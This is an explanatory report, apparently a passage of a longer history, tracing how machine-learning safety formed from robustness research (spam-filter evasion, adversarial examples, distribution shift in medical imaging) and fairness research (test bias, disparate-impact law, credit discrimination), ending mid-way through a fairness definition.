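# How machine learning safety research came together from separate application communities

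## What are robustness, fairness, control and specification problems?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Machine learning safety is the study of how such programs fail and how to prevent or catch the failures. Most of the problems it studies are older than the field. Designers of spam filters and image classifiers dealt with inputs that fooled their models. Researchers on lending and criminal justice found models that treated some groups of people worse than others. Engineers of robots and vehicles had to keep machines within safe limits. People who built game-playing agents and recommender systems repeatedly found that their programs scored well on the stated objective but missed its purpose.

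Each of these groups was an application community, meaning researchers who share a type of task and its data, venues and regulators. From about 2016, several groups proposed treating robustness, fairness, control and specification problems as one field. In this report, consolidation is the process by which separate communities come to share definitions, problem lists, methods, venues and co-authors.

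### Learning from examples

A hypothetical hospital runs a programme of extra care, with home visits and regular calls from a nurse, but has fewer places than patients. It wants a model to rank patients for the places. It takes *n* patients from its old records. For patient *i*, the input *x_i* is a list of numbers (age, diagnoses, test results, past admissions) and the label *y_i* is the outcome the model should learn to predict. The hospital uses the cost of the patient's care in the following year as the label, because the billing office has that number for everybody. Learning from such input-label pairs is called supervised learning.

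The model itself is a function *f* with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, written φ. A loss *L* measures how bad a single prediction is. A common choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, give the standard name for the average loss over the training examples, the empirical risk:

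$$R_{\text{emp}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the parameters φ that make this average as small as possible. In practice, a computer finds a small change to the parameters that would lower the average, makes it, and repeats.

Suppose a model predicts the cost of care for three patients, and the actual costs are 2, 5 and 20 thousand dollars. One setting of the parameters predicts 3, 5 and 14, which gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 36 and an average of about 12.3. Another predicts 4, 8 and 19, which gives squared errors of 4, 9 and 1 and an average of about 4.7. Empirical risk minimisation picks the second setting because its average squared error is lower, even though its predictions are worse for two of the three patients.

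Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives the classic explanation of why a low average loss on past patients can tell us something about new ones. The goal is to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss on a new case. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the probability distribution that the cases come from. But if every case, old or new, is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, the average loss on the training set approaches the risk as the number of examples grows. For yes-or-no predictions, Vapnik gave a bound on the gap between the two. The bound shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to a measure of how flexible the family of functions is. It holds for any distribution, as long as the distribution does not change.

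His own test case was handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal database, with 9,709 examples for training and 2,007 for testing. A five-layer neural network that minimised the empirical risk got 5.1% of the test digits wrong, compared with about 2.5% for people, and refinements of the principle lowered the error rate to 3.3%. Both sets came from the same database, so these error rates measure performance on mail of the same kind.

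Empirical risk minimisation depends on the assumption of one fixed distribution. When the data in use differ from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift, it offers no protection, according to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026). *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that, even without such a shift, the theory describes what happens over very many cases, whereas a system in use meets only a finite number, and the harm it does depends on what happens in those.

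### Learning from rewards

Now suppose the hospital also lets a learned program run an infusion pump that feeds a blood-pressure drug into a patient's vein. Here there are no labels, and the natural method is reinforcement learning. The program (the "agent") observes a state, such as the patient's blood pressure and the current flow rate. It takes an action by raising the rate, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result, say +1 for each hour in which the pressure is on target. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time. A survey with the same main title explains that this differs from supervised learning because the agent learns what reward it got and which state came next, but not which action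 would have been best in the long run. A wrong dose also changes the state from which the next decision starts, whereas a wrong cost prediction leaves the next patient as they were, and this difference matters for safety.

### One hospital, four failures

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from the training data, whether by chance or by an opponent's design. At the first hospital, doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect serious illness, so the presence of a result predicts high costs, and the model learns to rely on it. The training data could not have revealed this fault, which appears when a second hospital buys the model and gives the test to everyone on admission. The model then ranks healthy people near the top.

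These drops can be large. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) cites a comparison of six image collections in which performance fell by more than half, on average, when a model was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. An adversary can also cause the change. A clinic that wants its own patients in the programme might add harmless-looking diagnosis codes to their records until the score goes up. An input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) separates three kinds of error: error on fresh data from the training distribution, the additional error caused by a shift, and error caused by an adversary.

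Fairness problems concern which people a model's errors affect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training patients belong to group A and 100 to group B, and that the loss counts wrong decisions. One setting of the parameters misjudges 5% of group A and 25% of group B, which makes 45 + 25 = 70 errors, or 7% overall. Another misjudges 8% of each group. Empirical risk minimisation selects the first because it makes fewer errors overall, and a patient in group B is then five times as likely to be misjudged as a patient in group A. A fairness criterion rules out some such differences. It might require that the model overlook the same share of seriously ill patients in both groups, or that both groups get places at the same rate. A model can meet one of these requirements while breaking the other.

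Small groups are also at a disadvantage when a decision system acts only if the model's estimated probability passes a threshold, as Hellström and colleagues describe. Less data usually means more uncertainty, so members of a group with few records can fall below the threshold even when the model's best guess is in their favour. Hellström and colleagues also mention a New Zealand passport system that rejected an Asian man's photograph because his eyes were supposedly closed, and suggest that it may have learned from too few pictures of Asian men.

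The pump illustrates the control problem, which is to keep a physical or simulated system within safe states by choosing its actions. Suppose the safe range is 2 to 10 millilitres an hour, and the reward is +1 for an hour on target, with a penalty of 10 for an hour outside the safe range. A cautious policy is on target in 90% of hours and never leaves the range, so it earns 0.90 an hour. A bolder policy is on target in 96% of hours but leaves the range in one hour out of 500, so it earns 0.96 minus 0.02, or 0.94, and scores higher. A control engineer would object to this comparison because the pump must stay within the safe range at every moment, and a better average doesn't justify leaving it. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, control theory has helped engineers build aircraft and cars that they can validate to an extremely low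 chance of failure, but machine learning had nothing similar when CSET made the comparison.

The remaining problem is the choice of label. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but trained its model to predict cost, as the makers of one real health-care model did. Someone who is very ill but rarely sees a doctor costs little, so the model can predict cost perfectly, at every hospital and for every group, and still pass over that person. This is a specification problem, in which the statement of what the system should do fails to match what people want from it. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants (rank by need), the design specification is what the designer writes into the system (rank by predicted cost), and the revealed specification is what the system does. Cost is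 a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for need. Rudner and Toner argue that the usual design of learning algorithms forces designers to use proxies, and that good ones get harder to find as tasks get more complex. Scoring well on the stated objective while missing its purpose is called specification gaming, or reward hacking if the objective is a reward.

The four kinds of problem overlap. The bold pump policy arguably won only because the penalty was too small, which makes it a specification problem as well. Rudner and Toner's examples include an Amazon tool that rated job applicants by their similarity to people the company had already hired, so it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". They classify this as misspecification, while a fairness researcher would classify it as discrimination, and both would be right. The four names are therefore better read as questions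 to ask about a system than as separate categories of failure.

### Words that change meaning between communities

"Control" has at least two meanings. In writing about advanced AI, it often means the ability of people to supervise, correct or shut down an AI system. Here it is used in the engineering sense. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) recount how the United States set up a wartime research committee in 1940 with a division for control systems, which developed gun directors and radar-controlled devices. They also describe how the mathematician Norbert Wiener went on to build a general theory of control and communication, which he called cybernetics. Control in this sense is closely related to reinforcement learning. Duarte and colleagues describe both in terms of states, actions and rewards, and say the main difference is that classical control methods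 start from an exact mathematical model of the system, while reinforcement learning works without one.

"Bias" is even more ambiguous, and Hellström and colleagues needed a taxonomy to sort out its meanings. In learning theory, bias is a preference for some functions over others, a usage they trace to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. This preference is useful because a learner without it can memorise its examples but has no basis for guessing about the next case. In law, bias is judgement from preconceived notions. Historical bias comes from problems in the world that the data record, so it can be present even when the data are accurate. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) adds that in everyday speech the word often means only a personal liking. Below, "bias" means that a model's decisions or errors put some group of people at a disadvantage, and "inductive bias" refers to the learning theory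 sense.

In software engineering, a specification is a document that people can review line by line and check a program against. Mohseni and colleagues hold that this is generally not feasible for a learned model, which learns its task from training data. The word has a narrower and more exact meaning in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a safety specification as a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. This report uses "specification" for any statement of what a system should do, whether a loss, a reward or a formal requirement.

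In specification research, a proxy stands in for the goal, but in fairness research it usually stands in for a protected attribute such as race. A postal area, for example, may still carry much of the same information after race is deleted from the records. "Robustness" also has more than one meaning. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) separates robustness against tiny deliberate changes from robustness against large shifts, and attributes the differences within this research mainly to different ideas of what the word should mean.

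### How to tell whether communities have become one field

A shared label is weak evidence of a single field, since people can adopt a name without changing what they read or whom they work with. Even CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which mapped the literature through citations, cautiously calls its subject "a research field (or set of research fields)". Five signs are stronger evidence.

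- A common definition. Researchers from different communities mean the same thing by the same word, or at least can translate. Robustness shows how far off this can be: *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) observes that the meanings which different communities give it "overlap only a little".
- A common list of problems. CSET's introduction to AI safety sorts the subject into robustness, specification and assurance, and describes assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. (Below, assurance has a broader sense: producing evidence that a system meets its safety requirements, and monitoring it in use.) Fairness has no heading of its own on that list. Someone who came from research on lending might well ask whether their work is part of the field at all.
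- Methods that transfer. A technique from one community solves a problem in another without being rebuilt from scratch. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of automotive safety practice in which about 40% of the methods for ordinary software did not apply to machine-learning models.
- Shared venues and funding. People submit to the same conferences, review each other's papers and compete for the same grants. An organiser or a funder can bring this about fairly quickly, so on its own it is weak evidence that the research has changed.
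- Shared authors and citations. Researchers write papers with people from the other communities and build on their results. This is the easiest sign to count, though a raw count treats a citation that dismisses a paper the same as one that depends on it.

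## How did robustness research grow out of spam filtering, image recognition and medicine?

Robustness research grew out of two parallel lines of work. Security researchers studied opponents who alter inputs on purpose, at first mostly spammers. Statisticians and people who worked with text, photographs and medical scans studied data that change without anyone tampering with them. Both groups ran into the same problem with empirical risk minimisation, which assumes that all data come from one fixed distribution.

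### Spam filtering as a game

The usual spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. If a spam message scores 5 points above the threshold, a spammer can append five harmless words with a weight of −1.2 each to bring it to 1 point below. The message then gets through without any change to the sales pitch.

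Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game with payoffs for both sides. In their experiments the filter earned 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message it let through, and lost at least 10 for each legitimate message it blocked. The sender earned 20 points for each spam message that arrived and paid 1 point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words never paid. An ordinary filter estimates how likely a message *x′* would be if it were spam. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues proposed also asks which original spam messages a cost-minimising sender would have turned into *x′*, and adds up their probabilities:

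$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here *A(x)* is the message that the sender sends in place of *x*.

The researchers tested a plain spam filter and one that allowed for the sender's strategy on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The plain filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody tampered with them, and all 481 once the sender could add words. The second filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 spam messages and the plain filter missed 408.

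These results rest on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows the filter exactly. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, and when spammers could add words, the two sides never settled into stable strategies. After retraining, the filter treated words borrowed from legitimate mail as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped those words, so they looked harmless again in a later round.

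Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the sender knows the filter. Their sender can only send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The attack starts with one spam message and one legitimate message and changes one into the other word by word until the filter's verdict flips. This produces two messages that differ by a single word, one blocked and one delivered, which the sender can use to test other words. For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek proved that a sender can disguise spam with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a number of test messages that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

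They tried it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but fits them differently. Finding a disguise against naive Bayes took a median of 261,000 test messages. Using a list of the 1,000 most common words instead cut that to about 25,000 but raised the median disguise to 34 changes. These medians leave out the attempts in which the sender never found a starting pair, about 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

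In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied senders who could not test messages against the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers already did this that the words had become a sign of spam. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With a well-chosen source of text, 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. When senders could run tests, 30 words were enough. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to fool when senders could run tests. A better score on ordinary data was therefore no guide to how well a filter would withstand attack.

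Other security researchers generalised from spam. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their example a system that watches a computer network for intrusions, and sorted attacks on learning systems by three properties:

- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data, and an exploratory attack only probes the finished model.
- Specificity. A targeted attack aims at a particular input, while an indiscriminate one accepts any error of the right kind.
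- Security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack causes so many errors that people switch the system off.

The spam attacks above are exploratory integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs past a trained system without altering its training. Barreno and colleagues used "stationarity" for the assumption that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution. They pointed out that continual learning after release helps a system handle gradual change but also lets an attacker influence what it learns. They described their list of defences as speculative.

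### Two papers from 2013

Adversarial machine learning had its name before deep learning reached the field. Huang, Joseph and colleagues called it "an emerging field of study" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that grew out of a 2010 talk. Most of the early attacks, though, worked on filters that add up weights, and some researchers hoped that models with a more complicated structure would resist. In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall a detector of malicious PDF files that seemed to confirm this. Its designers' most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. But they had in effect designed the attack for simpler models, so its failure was little evidence that the detector would resist a better attack.

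That better attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013. A detector of this kind computes a score *g(x)* and flags the file if the score is positive. For many models, including neural networks, calculus gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, recomputes the direction and repeats, without going further than a set distance from the original file *x₀*:

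$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

The distance limit represents the changes an attacker can practically make. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense, and someone who hides malware in a PDF can add content to the file but can't feasibly remove what is already there.

An attacker who repeatedly alters a file to lower the detector's score can end up with a file unlike any real one, for which the score means little. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the altered file towards known legitimate ones. They also described an attacker who has no access to the detector, and who instead trains a substitute on similar data, attacks it, and uses the result on the real target. Their attacks easily evaded PDF malware detectors. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a demonstration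 on handwritten digits, in which the model classified an image as a 7 although any person would read it as a 3. According to the report, attacks on neural networks mostly failed without the added term, but were highly successful with it when the attacker knew the model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were not thinking about attackers. They wanted to know what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, and whether the network's output is stable when the image barely changes. For an image *x* and any wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network *f* answer *l*:

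$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values in its valid range. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried, and it was hard to see. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled various altered pictures "ostrich". The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs.

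Random noise reduces accuracy far less than tailored changes do. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly, whereas much fainter tailored changes reduced its accuracy to zero. The tailored changes also carried over between models. Images altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units made a smaller network wrong in 20.3% of cases, while somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors. Transfer in the opposite direction reached only 6.6%, but Szegedy and colleagues could still rule out that adversarial examples were merely an accident of one training run.

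### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier described these examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, and other researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. In a model that multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can change every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and an average weight of 0.1, the total moves by 0.1 if there are 100 inputs and by 100 if there are 100,000. An image has many pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

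Neural networks aren't linear as a whole, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore approximated the network's loss *J* by a linear function around the given image, which gives the attack in one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, *x* is the image and *y* is its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves up or down by at most ε. In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, recognised a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

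The success of such a crude method is the main evidence for the linear explanation. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network. The method also made a remedy practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network with equal weight on the loss for ordinary images and the loss for freshly altered ones, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The remedy was only partial, even against the same one-step method used in training. When an altered image misled the model, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

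For linear models, this attack is close to what spammers were already doing. Both use the model's weights to choose their changes, though a spammer makes large changes to a few heavily weighted words and the image attack makes small changes to every pixel. However, the related-work section of the 2014 paper covers only Szegedy and colleagues and two follow-up papers, and doesn't mention spam or malware.

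### The dispute over when the field began

Biggio and Roli objected that a growing number of papers in computer vision, and even in computer security, dated adversarial machine learning from 2014, when work on spam filters had started it in 2004. As evidence of earlier work, they listed a 2007 workshop at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a yearly workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. They also gave examples of rediscovery. In one, researchers broke another group's defence, called distillation, by attacking a substitute model, which was essentially the approach that Biggio and colleagues had described in 2013.

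Biggio and Roli are hardly neutral, as both co-wrote the 2013 paper whose priority is at stake. But the documents support them on the dates, since the papers from 2004 to 2006 clearly pose the problem and analyse it. The claim that image researchers only rediscovered known facts needs qualifying. Biggio and Roli say that the two 2013 papers started from different premises, and that Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that the changes were nearly invisible. The spam literature had given no reason to expect this.

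The different starting points also led to different ways of testing. Researchers who study a network's stability look for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and Roli argue that this is the wrong test for security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will use whatever changes are available to make the error as certain as possible. They recommend plotting a model's accuracy against increasingly strong attacks. The plot may show that the model with the best accuracy in normal use is the first to lose most of that accuracy as attacks get stronger.

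### Change without an opponent

Survey statisticians had long known that the people who answer a survey may differ from the population. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira gave a general treatment of what he called covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs changes, from *p*_train(*x*) to *p*_use(*x*), but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The remedy is to weight each training example by how much more common such inputs are in use than in training:

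$$R_w(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\, L\big(y_i, f_\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose 80% of the patients in one hospital's training data are under 65, while a second hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the average loss is 1 for younger patients and 4 for older ones, the ordinary average is 1.6, but the weighted average is 2.5, which would be the average loss at the second hospital.

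Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few examples, so it varies more from sample to sample. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, the weights are the best choice when no setting of the parameters fits the true relation, and that equal weights are better when one does. The method also fails if some kind of patient never appears in the training data, because there is no example to weight. It doesn't help when the relation itself changes either, as with the blood test that the second hospital gave to everyone.

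Dalvi and colleagues noted that methods for handling changing data let the distribution drift over time but don't let the drift depend on the filter. These methods therefore don't account for spammers, who change their messages in response to the filter.

Language researchers faced a version of the problem in which the inputs themselves were new. A program trained on book reviews to predict whether a reviewer liked the product has no examples of the word "leaking", which matters a great deal in reviews of kitchen appliances. John Blitzer and colleagues proposed a solution in 2006 and extended it to product reviews in 2007. They picked words that are used similarly in both kinds of text, such as "excellent", and used unlabelled reviews to learn which other words tend to occur with them. Words from the two kinds of review that tend to occur with the same chosen words are then treated as similar.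 Across four types of product, this removed an average of 46% of the extra error caused by switching from one type to another. Researchers call the general task domain adaptation, and it usually requires some data from the new setting, even if unlabelled, which a hospital may not have when it buys a finished model.

In computer vision, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested in 2011 how representative the field's image collections were. They trained a classifier to guess which of twelve collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. The collections were all meant to sample the visual world, but they evidently differed in recognisable ways. Torralba and Efros then trained models to find cars and people in one collection and tested them on others, the same design as the six-collection comparison in which performance fell by more than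 half on average.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though the models that had done best on the old test set also did best on the new one.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

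Medicine supplied a clear case of a model that succeeded for the wrong reason. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They measured performance by the chance that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Models performed significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five such comparisons.

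The explanation was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would therefore have scored 0.861 on the combined data. The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and most parts of an image contained clues to it. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai images could therefore score higher on tests using the same two sources without learning anything about lungs.

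Training a separate model for each hospital doesn't necessarily solve this. According to the pneumonia study, a hospital may use one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients, in which case the choice of scanner indicates how ill the patient is likely to be. A similar problem arose during the pandemic, when researchers combined COVID-19 scans from many public sources and often took the healthy scans from different sources than the infected ones. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

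### One benchmark for many applications

Each of these communities had found the problem in its own data, and it was hard to tell whether a remedy from one would work in another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common benchmark for testing this, made up of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice. They include tumour images from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different years and regions. Its 23 authors include machine-learning researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, as well as people from a drug-discovery company and a French institute for agricultural research.

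Models given standard training performed substantially worse under the shift on every dataset. One model recognised tumour tissue with 93.2% accuracy at the hospitals in its training data but only 70.3% at a new one. More surprisingly, existing methods for dealing with distribution shift, including worst-case training over groups, did not close the gap, although many had looked promising on artificial shifts or in a single application. One of the datasets also tests whether a filter for toxic comments works equally well on comments that mention different demographic groups, which is as much a fairness question as a robustness question. Koh and colleagues thus gave researchers from several applications a shared list of problems. However, they did not include adversaries, so the benchmark did not connect the two lines of research.

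Neither kind of robustness has a general solution. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 74% under attack on small photographs, the standard test for tiny deliberate changes, when accuracy without an attack was close to 100%. Javier Rando and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), described a decade of slow progress even on such toy problems. They expect progress to be even harder with language models, where it is harder to define a successful attack or tell whether a defence works. For shifts without an opponent, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) still took as its starting point the weakness that Shimodaira had addressed in 2000.

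## How did fairness research grow out of testing, lending and criminal justice?

The first mathematical definitions of fairness came from Americans who studied tests for college admission and hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred racial discrimination by universities that took federal money and by employers with 15 or more employees, and people soon asked whether the usual tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traced the research that followed and found that between 1966 and 1976 test researchers defined many of the criteria that machine-learning researchers have used since about 2011.

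### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for or against a group if its predictions for that group were consistently wrong in one direction. Suppose a college uses one formula to predict every student's first-year grades from admission scores. If the formula predicts an average of 2.4 for students who score 500, but black students with that score average 2.6, the test is biased against them and probably unfair. Cleary compared scores with grades at three integrated colleges and found little sign of such bias. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

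Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that accurate predictions don't guarantee a fair selection. Suppose half of the applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B would succeed at a job. Under Thorndike's definition, an employer who hires half of group A must hire 30% of group B. An employer using an imperfect test that satisfies Cleary's definition can still end up hiring far less than 30% of group B.

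Cleary's definition comes close to what machine-learning researchers now call sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of success whatever their group. The two match exactly only if her condition holds for every group and the scores and outcomes follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no modern counterpart to Thorndike's ratio. The exact matches came a little later:

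- Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that, of the people who would succeed, a test should select the same share in each group. Machine-learning researchers introduced this in 2016 as equality of opportunity.
- Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, the requirement that the same share of the selected people should succeed in each group. The modern name is predictive parity.
- Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick extended both ideas in 1976 to the people whom a test rejects. Their extension of Cole's criterion, now called equalised odds or separation, also requires that a test reject the same share of would-be failures in each group.

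Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such definitions conflict. He wrote them as conditions on correlations between group membership *A*, test score *R* and outcome *Y*:

$$\text{Cleary: } \rho_{AR} = \frac{\rho_{AY}}{\rho_{RY}} \qquad \text{Thorndike: } \rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY} \qquad \text{a third: } \rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY}\,\rho_{RY}$$

The third condition, a version of separation, requires group membership to be uncorrelated with the score among people with the same outcome. If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with success and the test has a correlation of 0.5 with success, then the correlation between group membership and score must be 0.4 under Cleary's definition, 0.2 under Thorndike's and 0.1 under the third. The definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly (ρ_RY = 1) or if group membership is uncorrelated with success (ρ_AY = 0). Computer scientists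 found the same two exceptions 45 years later.

In 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness in testing, after which work on definitions of fairness nearly stopped. The definitions conflicted, and more mathematics could not show which one to use. Hunter and Schmidt (1976) connected them to ethical positions. For example, someone who believes in quotas thinks a group can claim a share of the places based on its share of the population, while an individualist wants to judge each applicant separately. Petersen and Novick concluded that criteria of group parity could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct, and preferred to weigh the social value of the outcomes directly. Test makers turned to a narrower problem that they could control, finding individual questions that people of equal ability answered differently depending on their group. Cole wrote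 in 2001 that all this work had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

Her verdict needs some qualification, because the profession did settle on a working standard. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes calibration as one of the widely accepted standards in educational and psychological testing. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group, which is close to Cleary's original idea.

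### Criteria from the law

American courts and regulators developed their own criteria. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring test that disproportionately excludes black applicants can be unlawful even if the employer meant no harm, unless the test is related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race or another protected attribute. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. If an employer hires 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 40/60, or about 67%, which is below the threshold. The employer could respond by showing that the test measured something the job required.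 Machine learning researchers call equal selection rates statistical parity, and the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formal test for datasets in 2015.

The law also limits the remedies. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked applicants against other members of their own ethnic group, which evened out selection rates. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Making a hiring model fairer by giving each group its own cut-off score may face the same legal objection.

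The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. Regulators allowed lenders to use statistical credit scores but generally forbade them to ask applicants about race, except for monitoring in mortgage lending. This kept race out of the scoring formulas, but it also left many lenders without the data to check whether proxies such as postal area produced much the same result as using race would have.

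Data miners, who search large databases for patterns, took up this problem in 2008, when Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published *Discrimination-aware data mining*. Their method extracts rules from a lender's past decisions and measures how much adding a protected attribute to each rule changes the rate of a given outcome. If the lender refused 20% of all applicants for car loans but 50% of the foreign workers among them, adding "foreign worker" to the rule multiplies the refusal rate by 2.5. An auditor can flag every rule for which this factor exceeds a legal limit. Pedreschi and colleagues also looked for indirect discrimination, in which a rule uses only a neighbourhood but census data link that neighbourhood to a protected group. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) trace awareness of bias in data-driven systems to this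 community, although older work on bias in computer systems had raised similar concerns.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave a different kind of definition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). They required that a system treat similar people similarly. Let *M(x)* be the probabilities with which the system assigns person *x* each possible decision, let *D* measure the difference between two such sets of probabilities, and let *d(x, y)* measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

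$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y)$$

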